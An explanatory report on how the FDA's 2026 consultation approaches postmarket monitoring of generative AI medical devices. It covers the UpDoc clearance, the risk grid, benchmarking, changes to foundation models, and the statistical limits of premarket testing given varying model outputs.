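# Monitoring generative AI medical devices after sale: the FDA's 2026 consultation

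## What is a generative AI medical device, and how does the FDA oversee it?

A generative AI medical device is a medical product whose main function depends on generative AI, the branch of artificial intelligence that produces new text, images or sound. Examples would include a chatbot that questions a patient and proposes a diagnosis, or software that drafts a radiologist's report from a chest X-ray. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell such products under the same law that covers pacemakers and thermometers. It has no separate rules for generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, to invite comment on whether it needs a different approach. The paper sets no policy.

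Much of that consultation concerns the period after a device goes on sale, because of how US law defines a device and when the FDA examines one.

### When software is a medical device

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which gives the FDA its powers, defines a device largely by its purpose. Broadly, a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose a disease or other condition, or to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. Software can meet this definition on its own, without hardware, and regulators then call it "software as a medical device".

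Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device in 2016. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for legislators, lists the excluded software: software for hospital administration, software that encourages a healthy lifestyle without reference to disease, electronic patient records, and software that only stores, transfers or displays certain data. Congress also excluded some clinical decision support software, which offers recommendations to health professionals. That exclusion is harder to apply because it has several conditions, including that the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation. It does not cover apps that advise patients directly.

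Whether a technology is a medical device depends on its purpose. A hospital that uses a language model to draft insurance requests is not using a medical device. In 2024 Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative feature to its over-the-counter products that turns users' readings into wellness recommendations. The company told MedTech Dive, a trade publication, that the feature needed no submission to the FDA. The agency also does not currently oversee commercial chatbots, although many people ask them medical questions. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools now on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". The discussion paper does little to clarify which tools the FDA regulates, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's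 alert to clients, lists this among the main questions the FDA left open.

Purpose also explains why the FDA regulates the finished device and not the AI model inside it. Many manufacturers will build on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that often comes from another company. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for the agency's advisory committee on digital health, gives the standard account of the legal position. Developers typically do not create a foundation model for a single product and generally do not intend it as a device. The same model could be used in a tool that finds tumour tissue in a biopsy image and in a chatbot that discusses the pathology report with the patient. The FDA has no device to regulate until a manufacturer gives the model a medical purpose.

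The 2026 discussion paper keeps to this position, stating that the FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". The line is quoted in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with FDA submissions. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that any evaluation would cover the final product as users encounter it, not only the foundation model. The manufacturer, the company legally responsible for the finished device, would have to carry out the evaluation. A manufacturer can therefore be answerable to the FDA for a product whose most important component belongs to someone else.

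### Three routes to market, and the duties that follow

The FDA sorts devices by risk into Class I (low), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). The class largely determines what a manufacturer must show before sale, and there are three main routes to market.

A manufacturer using the 510(k) route shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The comparison covers intended use, technology and performance, and often involves no clinical trial. In July 2025, FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,247 AI devices, of which 1,195 (96%) had come through this route.

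The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type, and later manufacturers can use that first device as their predicate.

Class III devices go through premarket approval. The manufacturer must supply clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective, and the FDA judges that evidence without comparing the device to any older product.

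The FDA says it "clears" a 510(k) device, "grants" a De Novo request and "approves" a Class III device. "Authorises" covers all three.

All three are forms of premarket review, which examines a device before it can be sold. After that, the manufacturer has postmarket duties. It must register with the FDA, list the device and keep its labelling truthful. It must also run a quality management system, which is a set of documented procedures for designing, testing, changing and following up its products. It must send the FDA an adverse event report when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission, unless it falls within a predetermined change control plan, in which the FDA has agreed to specified changes in advance.

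These duties mostly arise from events such as an injury, a fault or a redesign. They don't generally require a manufacturer to check periodically whether its device is still as accurate as it was at review, though the FDA can require this for a particular device. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same in use. That assumption is reasonable for a hip implant, but less so for AI software and even less so for generative AI.

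### What generative AI changes

A conventional AI device that looks for a collapsed lung, for example, accepts one kind of input, a chest X-ray, and returns one kind of output, a flag or no flag. The manufacturer tests it by running it on a few thousand X-rays with known diagnoses and counting the misses and false alarms. The FDA's 2024 briefing describes non-generative models like this as generally reproducible, even when nobody can fully explain how they reach a result.

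The same briefing defines a GenAI-enabled device as one in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality", meaning that it plays a critical role in the device's primary functions or directly enables its output. One example is a diagnostic chatbot. A patient can type anything into it, from laboratory results to a rambling account of last week's symptoms, in a combination the developers may never have encountered. The chatbot replies with newly composed text, which can differ if the patient asks the same thing again. One product may take a history, suggest diagnoses and discuss treatment in a single conversation. Some replies will be hallucinations, which are false statements that look authentic to the reader.

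The collapsed-lung method does not work well for such a product. In its discussion paper, as quoted by Eglovitch, the FDA accepts that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for testing on a representative sample to be practical. There is also a legal difficulty, because the FDA classifies a device by its intended use, which is hard to define for a device that can respond to almost any request. In 2024 the agency warned that it may struggle to apply its risk-based approach when a device's intended use is not well defined.

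Using a foundation model does not by itself cause these problems, and the finished device's inputs and outputs matter more. Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, reported the clearance of software that detects and locates lung nodules, collapsed lungs and other abnormalities on chest X-rays. A company derived the software from a foundation model, but its output is conventional, and a tester could score it in the conventional way.

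### UpDoc: a language model around a dose calculator

UpDoc, a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin, is the nearest thing to a GenAI-enabled device that has come through FDA review. The FDA cleared it through the 510(k) route (K253281) on 23 December 2025, about twelve weeks after receiving the application. UpDoc Inc. announced the clearance only on 25 June 2026. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), the company described the app as the first software as a medical device to put large language models in front of patients.

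According to the clearance documents from the FDA (2025), a clinician first enters a treatment plan through a web portal that specifies the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target range for blood glucose and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, either by typing them in or by speaking or chatting with a component called the UpDoc Agent. The software computes the next dose from the clinician's settings, and the app passes the instruction to the patient.

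No adjustment may exceed 20% in either direction unless the clinician specifies otherwise, so a patient on 30 units could move by at most 6 at a time. Increases come no more often than the clinician allows, typically every 3 to 10 days. Repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician. The app does not interpret symptoms. If a patient reports one that the plan does not cover, it locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. People with type 1 diabetes should not use it.

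The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* requires any later change that the company makes under its agreed change plan to preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", which means that the same inputs always yield the same dose. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, explains that the language model handles the conversation and a locked algorithm sets the dose. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* gives much the same account, though it reconstructs the design from public documents.

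This design made a limited review possible. The predicate was d-Nav, an insulin dose calculator that patients type their readings into, and the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists UpDoc under "Calculator, Drug Dose". The company submitted software and cybersecurity testing and studies of whether patients and clinicians could operate the app safely, but it did no clinical testing. Neither the 510(k) summary nor the decision summary contains the words "generative AI" or "language model". Both describe conversation as another way of entering data.

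That is a fair description of the conversation's purpose, but some generative risk remains. If a patient says "one-fifteen" and the agent records 150, the calculator could follow the clinician's instructions exactly and still return the wrong dose. The 20% limit would contain the harm from a single error, but the public summaries include no figure for how often such errors happen.

### How many there are

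The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised since 1995. The list held 1,614 devices in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) dates that update to 4 September. Most of the devices read medical images. Radiology accounted for 77% of the list in July 2025, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank.

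Grace Davis Jamison, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI device. Her statement seems to conflict with UpDoc's announcement three months earlier.

There are two plausible explanations. The FDA may not consider the language model "integral" to UpDoc, because patients can enter everything by hand and fixed rules set the dose. Alternatively, the FDA may have missed UpDoc when compiling its list of AI devices. The 2025 version of the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page cautions that the list is not comprehensive and that the agency compiles it mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries, which makes it easy to miss a device whose summary never mentions a language model. The FDA has announced that it will look for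 ways to tag devices that contain language models, and has encouraged companies to disclose them.

A looser definition gives a much higher count. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,016 authorisations and found more than 100 devices that use AI to generate data, none of them with a large language model. Any count of "generative" devices therefore needs to come with its definition. Under any of these definitions, the FDA has authorised no devices for open-ended conversation or free-text medical advice, the kind of product that prompted the consultation.

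The FDA has given "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up development and review but does not permit sale, to several generative AI products: a patient-facing application from RecovryAI, tools from Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports, and a pathology tool from Modella AI. A few generative products are also in an FDA pilot programme that lets companies collect real-world data without premarket authorisation. But the agency has no record yet of an authorised, open-ended generative device in routine use, so most of the evidence about how monitoring would work has to come from conventional AI devices and from generative tools that the FDA does not regulate.

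## What did the FDA ask about monitoring in August 2026?

The FDA published its discussion paper on 18 August 2026 and took comments until 19 October, under docket number FDA-2026-N-7874. The Digital Health Center of Excellence, a unit of the FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health, wrote it. The consultancy Innolitics counts 30 pages and 26 numbered questions in the paper. The questions cover risk assessment, evaluation before sale, monitoring after sale, foundation models, and agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps. Commenters could answer as many as they liked.

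On its web page for the paper, the FDA says the document is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency is not telling companies what evidence to include in future applications. It also does not address whether it already has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses.

That omission matters most for monitoring. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, judged that the ideas for premarket evaluation seem to fit the FDA's existing processes, while the postmarket ones may need new authority. The FDA already has some power over monitoring. According to the minutes of a public meeting, the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting* (2024), the agency's Jessica Paulsen cited an authorised software device for sepsis. Its "special controls", which are requirements the FDA sets for a particular type of device, included a plan for checking performance after sale. Paulsen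 suggested that the FDA could do the same for new types of generative device that come through the De Novo route. It is less clear whether the agency could require monitoring of every generative device, or place duties on hospitals and foundation model developers.

### The two-axis risk framework

The FDA is considering requiring more evidence and closer monitoring for riskier functions, so it needs a way to rank them. Its proposed grid has two axes. The first is the activity the software performs, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's alert, lists four positions along it:

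- giving information without directing anyone to act
- giving information that directs someone to act
- taking action under a health professional's supervision
- taking action with full autonomy

The second axis is the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, because little harm is likely if the advice is wrong. A system that starts orders for a clot-dissolving drug in a stroke patient ranks high, because the drug can cause fatal bleeding and no clinician is involved who could stop a mistaken order.

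A function's rank depends on both axes. Software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat acts as independently as the stroke system, but the FDA ranks it lower. According to Innolitics, advice on adjusting basal insulin ranks high even though the software only supplies information. The UpDoc app gives patients this kind of instruction.

The FDA is considering refinements that would assess risk across realistic conversations, because a chatbot may begin with general information and gradually start telling the patient what to do. The agency does not think that adding "talk to your doctor" makes an instruction any less directive. It may also treat functions for patients as riskier than the same functions for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. Sending too many or too few people to the emergency department would count as a safety problem.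 If the FDA kept these refinements, a monitoring programme that examined only single replies could miss a device that moved into a riskier part of the grid during a conversation.

Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The grid uses independence in place of probability, since errors are more likely to reach a patient when nobody reviews the output.

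The grid is still too vague for a manufacturer to know how much monitoring to do. Covington points out that the FDA does not match levels of testing or monitoring to regions of the grid, or explain how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected in its comment to the agency, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), that manufacturers and reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a device on either axis. It also warned that sharp boundaries could lead companies to design around the categories instead of the actual risk.

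### The tests that monitoring would reuse

For evaluation before sale, the FDA borrows from how doctors qualify, with examinations followed by supervised practice. The examination would be benchmarking, in which the manufacturer runs the finished device on a fixed set of test cases. The FDA lists ten things to test, including whether the device recognises an emergency, stays within its intended scope and gives consistent answers when a question is rephrased. Clinical confirmation would follow. This could range from running the device on past patients' data to a prospective clinical study, which the FDA does not expect in every case. One option in between is "shadow deployment", in which the device runs in a working clinic but its output does not affect care.

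These results would become the baseline for monitoring, and the manufacturer would repeat the benchmark later to see whether the device still met the same thresholds. Thresholds normally come from a device's design requirements, but Lenz notes that the FDA does not discuss how a manufacturer should write those requirements for a product with such varied outputs. A poorly chosen threshold would weaken the premarket test and every later repeat of it.

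### The questions about monitoring

The FDA describes three forms of monitoring: periodic re-benchmarking, clinicians' review of a sample of real inputs and outputs, and tracking performance for signs of drift. It asks how far it could rely on them and who would do the monitoring.

In Question 18, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if it relies more on monitoring afterwards. It asks because premarket tests may not fully capture the behaviour of a product whose outputs vary and whose components change. A useful comment in favour would explain which evidence could wait, for which devices, and what monitoring result should lead to a restriction or withdrawal.

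Lenz notes that FDA guidance on premarket approval and De Novo decisions already lets the agency authorise a device with some questions about its effectiveness unresolved and use postmarket data to answer them. In Lenz's experience, the FDA has been reluctant to do this. Question 18 seems to go further than that guidance because it covers uncertainty about risks as well as effectiveness.

Question 20 asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents", meaning AI systems that check the work of another AI system, could do some of the monitoring. Automation is appealing because a busy chatbot could produce far more text in a day than a panel of clinicians could read. A good answer would specify which checks to automate and how to find out whether the supervising system is reliable.

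For benchmarking, the FDA would expect the experts who grade a device's answers to be independent of both the manufacturer and the foundation model developer. Innolitics reports that the same would apply to a language model used as a grader. If the FDA extended this principle to monitoring, a manufacturer probably could not use another copy of the same model to supervise its device.

The FDA also asks how to divide responsibility for monitoring. MedTech Dive reported that the agency starts from the position that the manufacturer is responsible, but that clinicians, healthcare institutions and payers may have a role. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's advisory, adds professional societies and standards bodies to the list. Commenters can propose which party should do which task. For instance,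 a hospital can see what happened to a patient after the device gave its advice, which a manufacturer often cannot. But the FDA has authority over manufacturers, so a plan that depends on hospitals would need some other way to make them take part.

### The questions about changes

A generative device can change because the manufacturer updates or retrains it, the model itself keeps evolving, or another company updates the underlying foundation model. The manufacturer might also change the prompts (the standing instructions to the model), the sources from which the model retrieves information, or the guardrails that block unsafe outputs.

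In Question 22, the FDA asks which changes a manufacturer could handle within its own quality management system. For those changes, the manufacturer would test the new version, document the results and release it without asking the agency. Arnold & Porter describe a range of options, from internal documentation to FDA authorisation before release. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) falls between the two.

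In this question, the FDA asks commenters to sort changes by how much FDA involvement each needs. That is difficult with a language model, because rewording a single line of its instructions can affect answers on many subjects. An alternative would be to sort changes by their measured effect. The FDA suggests that a manufacturer could re-benchmark a modified device on the same capabilities it tested before sale, and those results could help show whether a change was minor. This would work only if the benchmark covered whatever the change affected.

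PCCPs require a manufacturer to know roughly what it will want to change. The FDA also asks what should happen when a manufacturer cannot fully specify modifications in advance, according to the trade article *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (Digital Health Insights, 2026). Lenz identifies a related gap in the quality management rules, which require new verification after a design change but not when performance drifts without one.

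In Question 24, the FDA asks how manufacturers should detect a developer's updates to the foundation model and evaluate their effects. Such updates can change a device without any action by its manufacturer, and possibly without the manufacturer's knowledge. Covington reports that the agency has contractual arrangements and technical controls in mind. A contract might require the developer to give notice of an update or keep the old version available. A technical control might be an automatic test that raises an alarm when the device's answers change. In October 2024, Innolitics had proposed to the FDA that the device run such a test every night.

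A manufacturer may have little power to get such a contract from a much larger supplier. In question 25, the FDA suggests a partial remedy, a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". The developer would give the FDA confidential information about its model, and manufacturers could refer to the file in their applications with the developer's permission. The file could include commitments to notify manufacturers of updates. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful.

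### Where the questions came from

Most of these topics had come up at the first meeting of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, on 20 and 21 November 2024. The committee spent the second day on postmarket monitoring. The FDA asked it what monitoring a generative device would need, how to keep performance consistent across many sites, and how to evaluate a device that sends queries to a consumer AI service that is not itself a medical device. The last question is an early version of Question 24.

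According to the FDA minutes, the committee favoured automated monitoring that could work at large scale and detect drift and hallucinations. It also discussed a limited release before full deployment and considered PCCPs a useful framework. Members accepted that manufacturers might know little about the foundation model they were using, and called for new tools to assess it and ways to reduce the resulting uncertainty.

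Two speakers spoke about the human work that automation might reduce. Nina Kottler of Radiology Partners described a study in which radiologists reviewed 3,000 reports and found clinically significant errors in 4.8% of the impressions (the summary conclusions) drafted by an AI system. After radiologists edited the drafts, the rate fell to 1%, though the minutes also give 0.5%. Dale Webster of Google told the committee that generative outputs still needed this kind of human judgement, which made monitoring at scale slow and expensive. Kottler's study shows that clinicians can find errors this way, but they read 3,000 reports to check a single system.

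Other speakers raised ideas that reappear in the 2026 questions. Yujan Shrestha of Innolitics proposed lighter premarket requirements in exchange for continuous checks after sale, which is essentially the trade in Question 18. Christopher Longhurst of UC San Diego wanted the FDA to have more authority over postmarket surveillance, with hospitals responsible for local testing. When asked about shared responsibility, Sonja Fulmer of the FDA said the agency oversees only device manufacturers but was interested in what others could contribute.

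In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how people were already monitoring AI devices. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), docket FDA-2025-N-4203, had six topics and covered all AI-enabled devices, including generative ones. It was open for comment until 1 December 2025.

| Topic | What the FDA asked |
|---|---|
| Performance metrics | Which measures of safety, effectiveness and reliability people use, how they define and weight them, and over what period |
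| Evaluation methods and infrastructure | Which tools and systems support monitoring, and how people balance expert review against automated checks |
| Data sources and quality | Which data people use, how they handle gaps and incompatible systems, and how outcomes and user feedback inform model updates |
| Triggers and responses | What prompts a closer evaluation, and how people define and respond to declining performance |
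| Human-AI interaction | How users' behaviour affects performance over time, and which designs, training and communication keep use safe |
| Other practices | What barriers and incentives people have met, and how they protect patients' privacy |

The FDA asked about current monitoring practices and was especially interested in methods already used at scale in clinical settings. Medtech industry groups opposed universal monitoring requirements in the docket, the trade publication Healthcare Dive reported.

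The FDA's 2025 request was about current monitoring practices, while the 2026 discussion paper is about what the agency might accept. Question 20 develops the 2025 question about expert review and automated checks. In 2025, however, the FDA did not ask whether monitoring could make up for weaker premarket evidence, how to divide responsibility for monitoring, or what to do when a foundation model developer updates its model.

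While that docket was still open, the advisory committee met again, on 6 November 2025, to discuss generative devices for mental health. The FDA asked members to consider an imaginary prescription app that used a language model to deliver therapy to adults with major depression. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee thought monitoring should mirror the evidence gathered before sale and follow trends over time. Re-benchmarking is one way to do that. Members also wanted to keep the app from drifting from its intended use and to let the prescriber see how the patient was using it.

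According to the FDA's longer summary, *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting* (2025), one committee member asked during the discussion with outside speakers how often a manufacturer should revalidate a system that changes continuously. Diana Zuckerman, president of the research group NCHR, thought such systems were nearly impossible to evaluate, especially for an understaffed agency. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argued that the FDA should examine drift before authorising a device rather than leave it to postmarket studies. Nine months later, the FDA nevertheless asked in Question 18 whether it could rely more on monitoring.

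### Since the comment period closed

The docket drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a news report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). On 3 November, Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the FDA plans to develop policy on generative AI in devices. Public reports up to early December mention neither a formal response to the comments nor a date for draft guidance.

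Guidance may take a long time. Covington compares the paper with the FDA's 2019 paper on AI devices in general. The FDA followed that one with an action plan in 2021 and published the main guidance documents years later. In the meantime it made policy through individual decisions, and it authorised the first PCCPs in 2020, several years before Congress explicitly gave it the power to do so. If it takes the same course with generative AI, manufacturers may first learn what monitoring it expects when it attaches conditions to a particular device.

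## How do varying outputs and changing models limit what testing before sale can show?

A premarket test covers a sample of a device's behaviour at one point in time. Because a GenAI-enabled device's answers vary, patients may receive answers that never came up in the test. The device, its patients and its users can also change afterwards, making the results out of date.

### Why the same question can get different answers

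A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility of large language models* (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) explains that this sampling can produce different outputs even when the prompt, the model and all the settings stay the same.

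A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. If z is a token's score and T is the temperature, the token's probability is e^(z/T) divided by the sum of that quantity over all tokens. For example, a patient reports chest tightness after climbing stairs, and the model has so far written "You should". At a temperature of 1, the next word might be "call" with a probability of 70%, "rest" with 20% and "book" with 10%. Halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which gives about 91%, 7% and 2%. About one answer in eleven still continues with "rest" or "book". The later words depend on this one, so the model might tell the patient to call an ambulance, rest for ten minutes or book an appointment.

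Many differences between runs are only in phrasing. But one word partway through an answer can influence the words after it and lead to a materially different conclusion, as *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* (2026) points out.

At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the most probable token, which ought to make the output repeatable. But the output can still vary when the model runs on a cloud provider's computers. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a study of finding patients' identifying details in clinical notes, explains why. Graphics chips do many additions in parallel, and the order of the additions affects how the result is rounded. The provider may also send identical requests to different hardware. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can decide between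 them, which may change all the later text.

Even without randomness, the model would still be sensitive to wording. "My dad's chest feels tight and he's 70" and "70-year-old man with chest tightness" could describe the same patient, but they are different inputs, so the model computes different scores for possible next tokens from the start of its answer. Listing the same symptoms in another order can have a similar effect.

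In draft guidance on AI-enabled software, quoted by Shyr and colleagues, the FDA recommends measuring repeatability (how closely results agree under the same conditions) and reproducibility (how closely they agree under different, prespecified conditions). According to Innolitics, one of the ten benchmark elements proposed in the 2026 discussion paper covers repeated runs, paraphrases, changes in the order of the input, and long conversations.

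Long conversations are the hardest of these to test, because each reply becomes part of the input for the next one. If a device could give three materially different replies at every turn, a ten-turn conversation could take 59,049 paths (3^10), even if the patient typed the same messages each time. A patient might ask what a diabetes drug does, then mention nausea, then ask about tonight's dose. By then the device may have moved from giving information to giving an instruction, such as "skip it". A single-question test might never trigger that change.

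*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) reports that models did not reliably revise their assessments as the evidence about a patient changed, so an early mistake could persist in later replies.

### What repeated runs have found

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from AI agents that place medical orders. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave agents 50 tasks in a test version of an electronic record system. The tasks included recording an observation, requesting a service, and ordering a medicine if a laboratory value called for it. They tested two models at two temperature settings and ran each task five times with identical inputs for each combination, for 1,000 runs in all.

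With the larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, at a temperature of 0.7, the agent placed an order at least once in 43 of the 50 tasks, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 26 tasks, the agent placed an order on some runs and none on others. In 28, it changed a coded value, a dose or the substance that a test would measure. The benchmark's pass-or-fail score often didn't show these differences, because all five runs failed in 22 of the 43 tasks.

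These rates probably do not apply to commercial devices. The researchers tested small models, compressed to run on a hospital's own hardware, and the larger one passed only 18% of its runs at that temperature. More generally, they found that a test score can stay the same while an agent's actions change.

Inconsistency also accounts for only some errors. *ALLMTS* (2026) describes an automated system for deciding how urgently patients need care. Its developers ran 50 scenarios ten times each through the system and through a language model on its own. The model on its own was right every time in 28 scenarios, wrong every time in 12, and sometimes right in the other 10. When it was wrong, it tended to rate patients as more urgent than they were. The developers' structured system was right every time in 47 scenarios and sometimes right in the other 3. An ordinary premarket test that ran each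 scenario once could therefore have found most of the unaided model's errors.

A model can give consistent but inaccurate answers. Shyr and colleagues generated 912,000 answers to medical licensing questions and real rare-disease cases, running each combination of case, prompt and model 100 times. They used older models, including GPT-4, and found no correlation between the consistency of the answers and the accuracy of the diagnoses.

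The best current models are more consistent, though they still fail on some simple tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 short tasks that most people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture or following an unusual formatting rule. The tasks came in groups of four close variants, and each model attempted every task six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. From the six attempts, the researchers calculated that these five models would get all four variants right on four tries each, or 16 answers in total, an average of 85.8% of the time.

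If failures were random, a model that was right 96.9% of the time, the average for those five, would get 16 answers in a row right only about 60% of the time. The actual figure is higher because failures cluster on particular tasks. Averaged across the models, about half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model failed on every attempt, and half from tasks where its result varied. In one group of four variants, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while the other three variants caused few problems. A tester who only repeated the original wording could miss such a failure no matter how many times they ran it.

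The exact percentages do not apply to medical devices because the tasks were not medical, the researchers had selected tasks that at least one model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On text-only tasks, the nine leading models scored between 83% and 97% on the 16-answer measure.

### What a clean test can prove

Consider a manufacturer that runs its chatbot on 300 independent test cases and finds no unsafe answers. If the true rate of unsafe answers is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

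(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

If patients then have 50,000 conversations with the chatbot each month and 1% are unsafe, 500 will be unsafe. The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot show this. A device with a true rate of 0.5%, or 250 unsafe conversations a month, would have a 22% chance of giving no unsafe answers in the 300 test cases. At 0.1%, or 50 a month, the chance would be 74%.

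A larger test narrows the range slowly. Lowering the upper bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without an error, and lowering it to 0.01%, or five conversations a month, would take about 30,000. Someone would have to grade every answer. Lenz expects sample size to be a challenge for manufacturers, and the FDA asks for advice on it in Question 12.

The 1% figure also depends on generous assumptions: that the test cases resemble real use, that they are independent of one another, and that the graders recognise every unsafe answer. Ten rewordings of one case are not ten independent cases. If the test uses single questions but patients have ten-turn conversations, the bound applies to single answers, and the share of conversations with an unsafe answer could be several times higher.

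Each test case may also need to be run many times, because a fault can appear on some runs and not others. If a device gives an unsafe answer on 5% of runs for one case, such as a patient with early signs of sepsis, a single run would miss the fault 95% of the time. Twenty runs would have a 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, chance of catching it at least once. A 95% chance takes 59 runs, and running all 300 cases that many times would produce 17,700 answers to grade.

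To estimate the overall rate of unsafe answers, running 6,000 different cases once each is usually more informative than running 300 cases 20 times each, because failures cluster in certain cases. Repeated runs are more useful for emergencies and other cases where even an occasional failure would be serious. They also help after an update, because if a case passed once before the update and failed once afterwards, the difference could easily be chance.

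### Four ways performance can change after release

Even a very large test before sale covers only the device, patients and users of that time. Performance can later change for four reasons, and repeating the original test would not reveal all of them.

| What changes | Example | Could repeating the original test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer's prompt, retrieval sources or guardrails | A new instruction tells the chatbot to give shorter answers | Yes, if the test covers the affected topics |
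| The foundation model | The supplier puts a new version behind the same name | Yes, if the test covers the affected topics |
| Patients or clinical practice | A new guideline lowers the recommended dose | No, because the cases and expected answers are out of date |
| Users' reliance on the device | Radiologists stop rereading the AI's drafts | No, because the test measures the device without its users |

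**The manufacturer's changes.** A manufacturer can alter a device's answers without changing the model. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review of AI advice on cancer treatment, describes a tool that gave the model Claude 2 the text of clinical guidelines. The tool was 89% accurate, compared with 86% for Claude 2 alone. Settings that affect speed and cost can also change the answers. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score on the 16-answer measure fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. A manufacturer that wanted faster replies might make the same change and notice little difference in casual use.

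**Foundation model updates.** Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, measured how GPT-4's results on a fixed medical task changed over 19 months. They gave it transcripts of 321 follow-up calls from a Chinese heart-disease trial and asked it to determine, for example, whether the participant had died, gone into hospital or taken medication. They repeated the test twice during that period and compared GPT-4's answers with those of human reviewers.

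| Measure | September 2023 | January 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement with reviewers | 87.5% | 83.4% | 87.3% |
| Sensitivity (share of true "yes" answers found) | 96.1% | 94.7% | 91.7% |
| Specificity (share of true "no" answers found) | 90.8% | 80.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-4's overall agreement was almost the same in 2025 as in 2023, but its errors had changed. Out of 1,000 questions with a true answer of "yes", it would have missed 39 in 2023 and 83 in 2025. A manufacturer that tracked only overall agreement would have overlooked this rise in missed cases, which could be decisive for a device that screens for emergencies. Shi and colleagues were comparing GPT-4 with their own model, which performed better, and the task was to classify calls, not to advise patients.

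Updates can also improve a device. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* compared chatbots' answers to 12 clinical scenarios between April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven scenarios, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some of the new answers were closer to clinical guidelines and others further from them. The study cannot show how many of these changes came from updates, because it used so few scenarios and answers can vary from run to run.

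In a letter titled *Same Name, Moving Target*, Zhang (2026) recalls that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions. More recently, Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the models Kelly and colleagues had used to develop their test, was retired before the final evaluation, and requests for it went to its successor.

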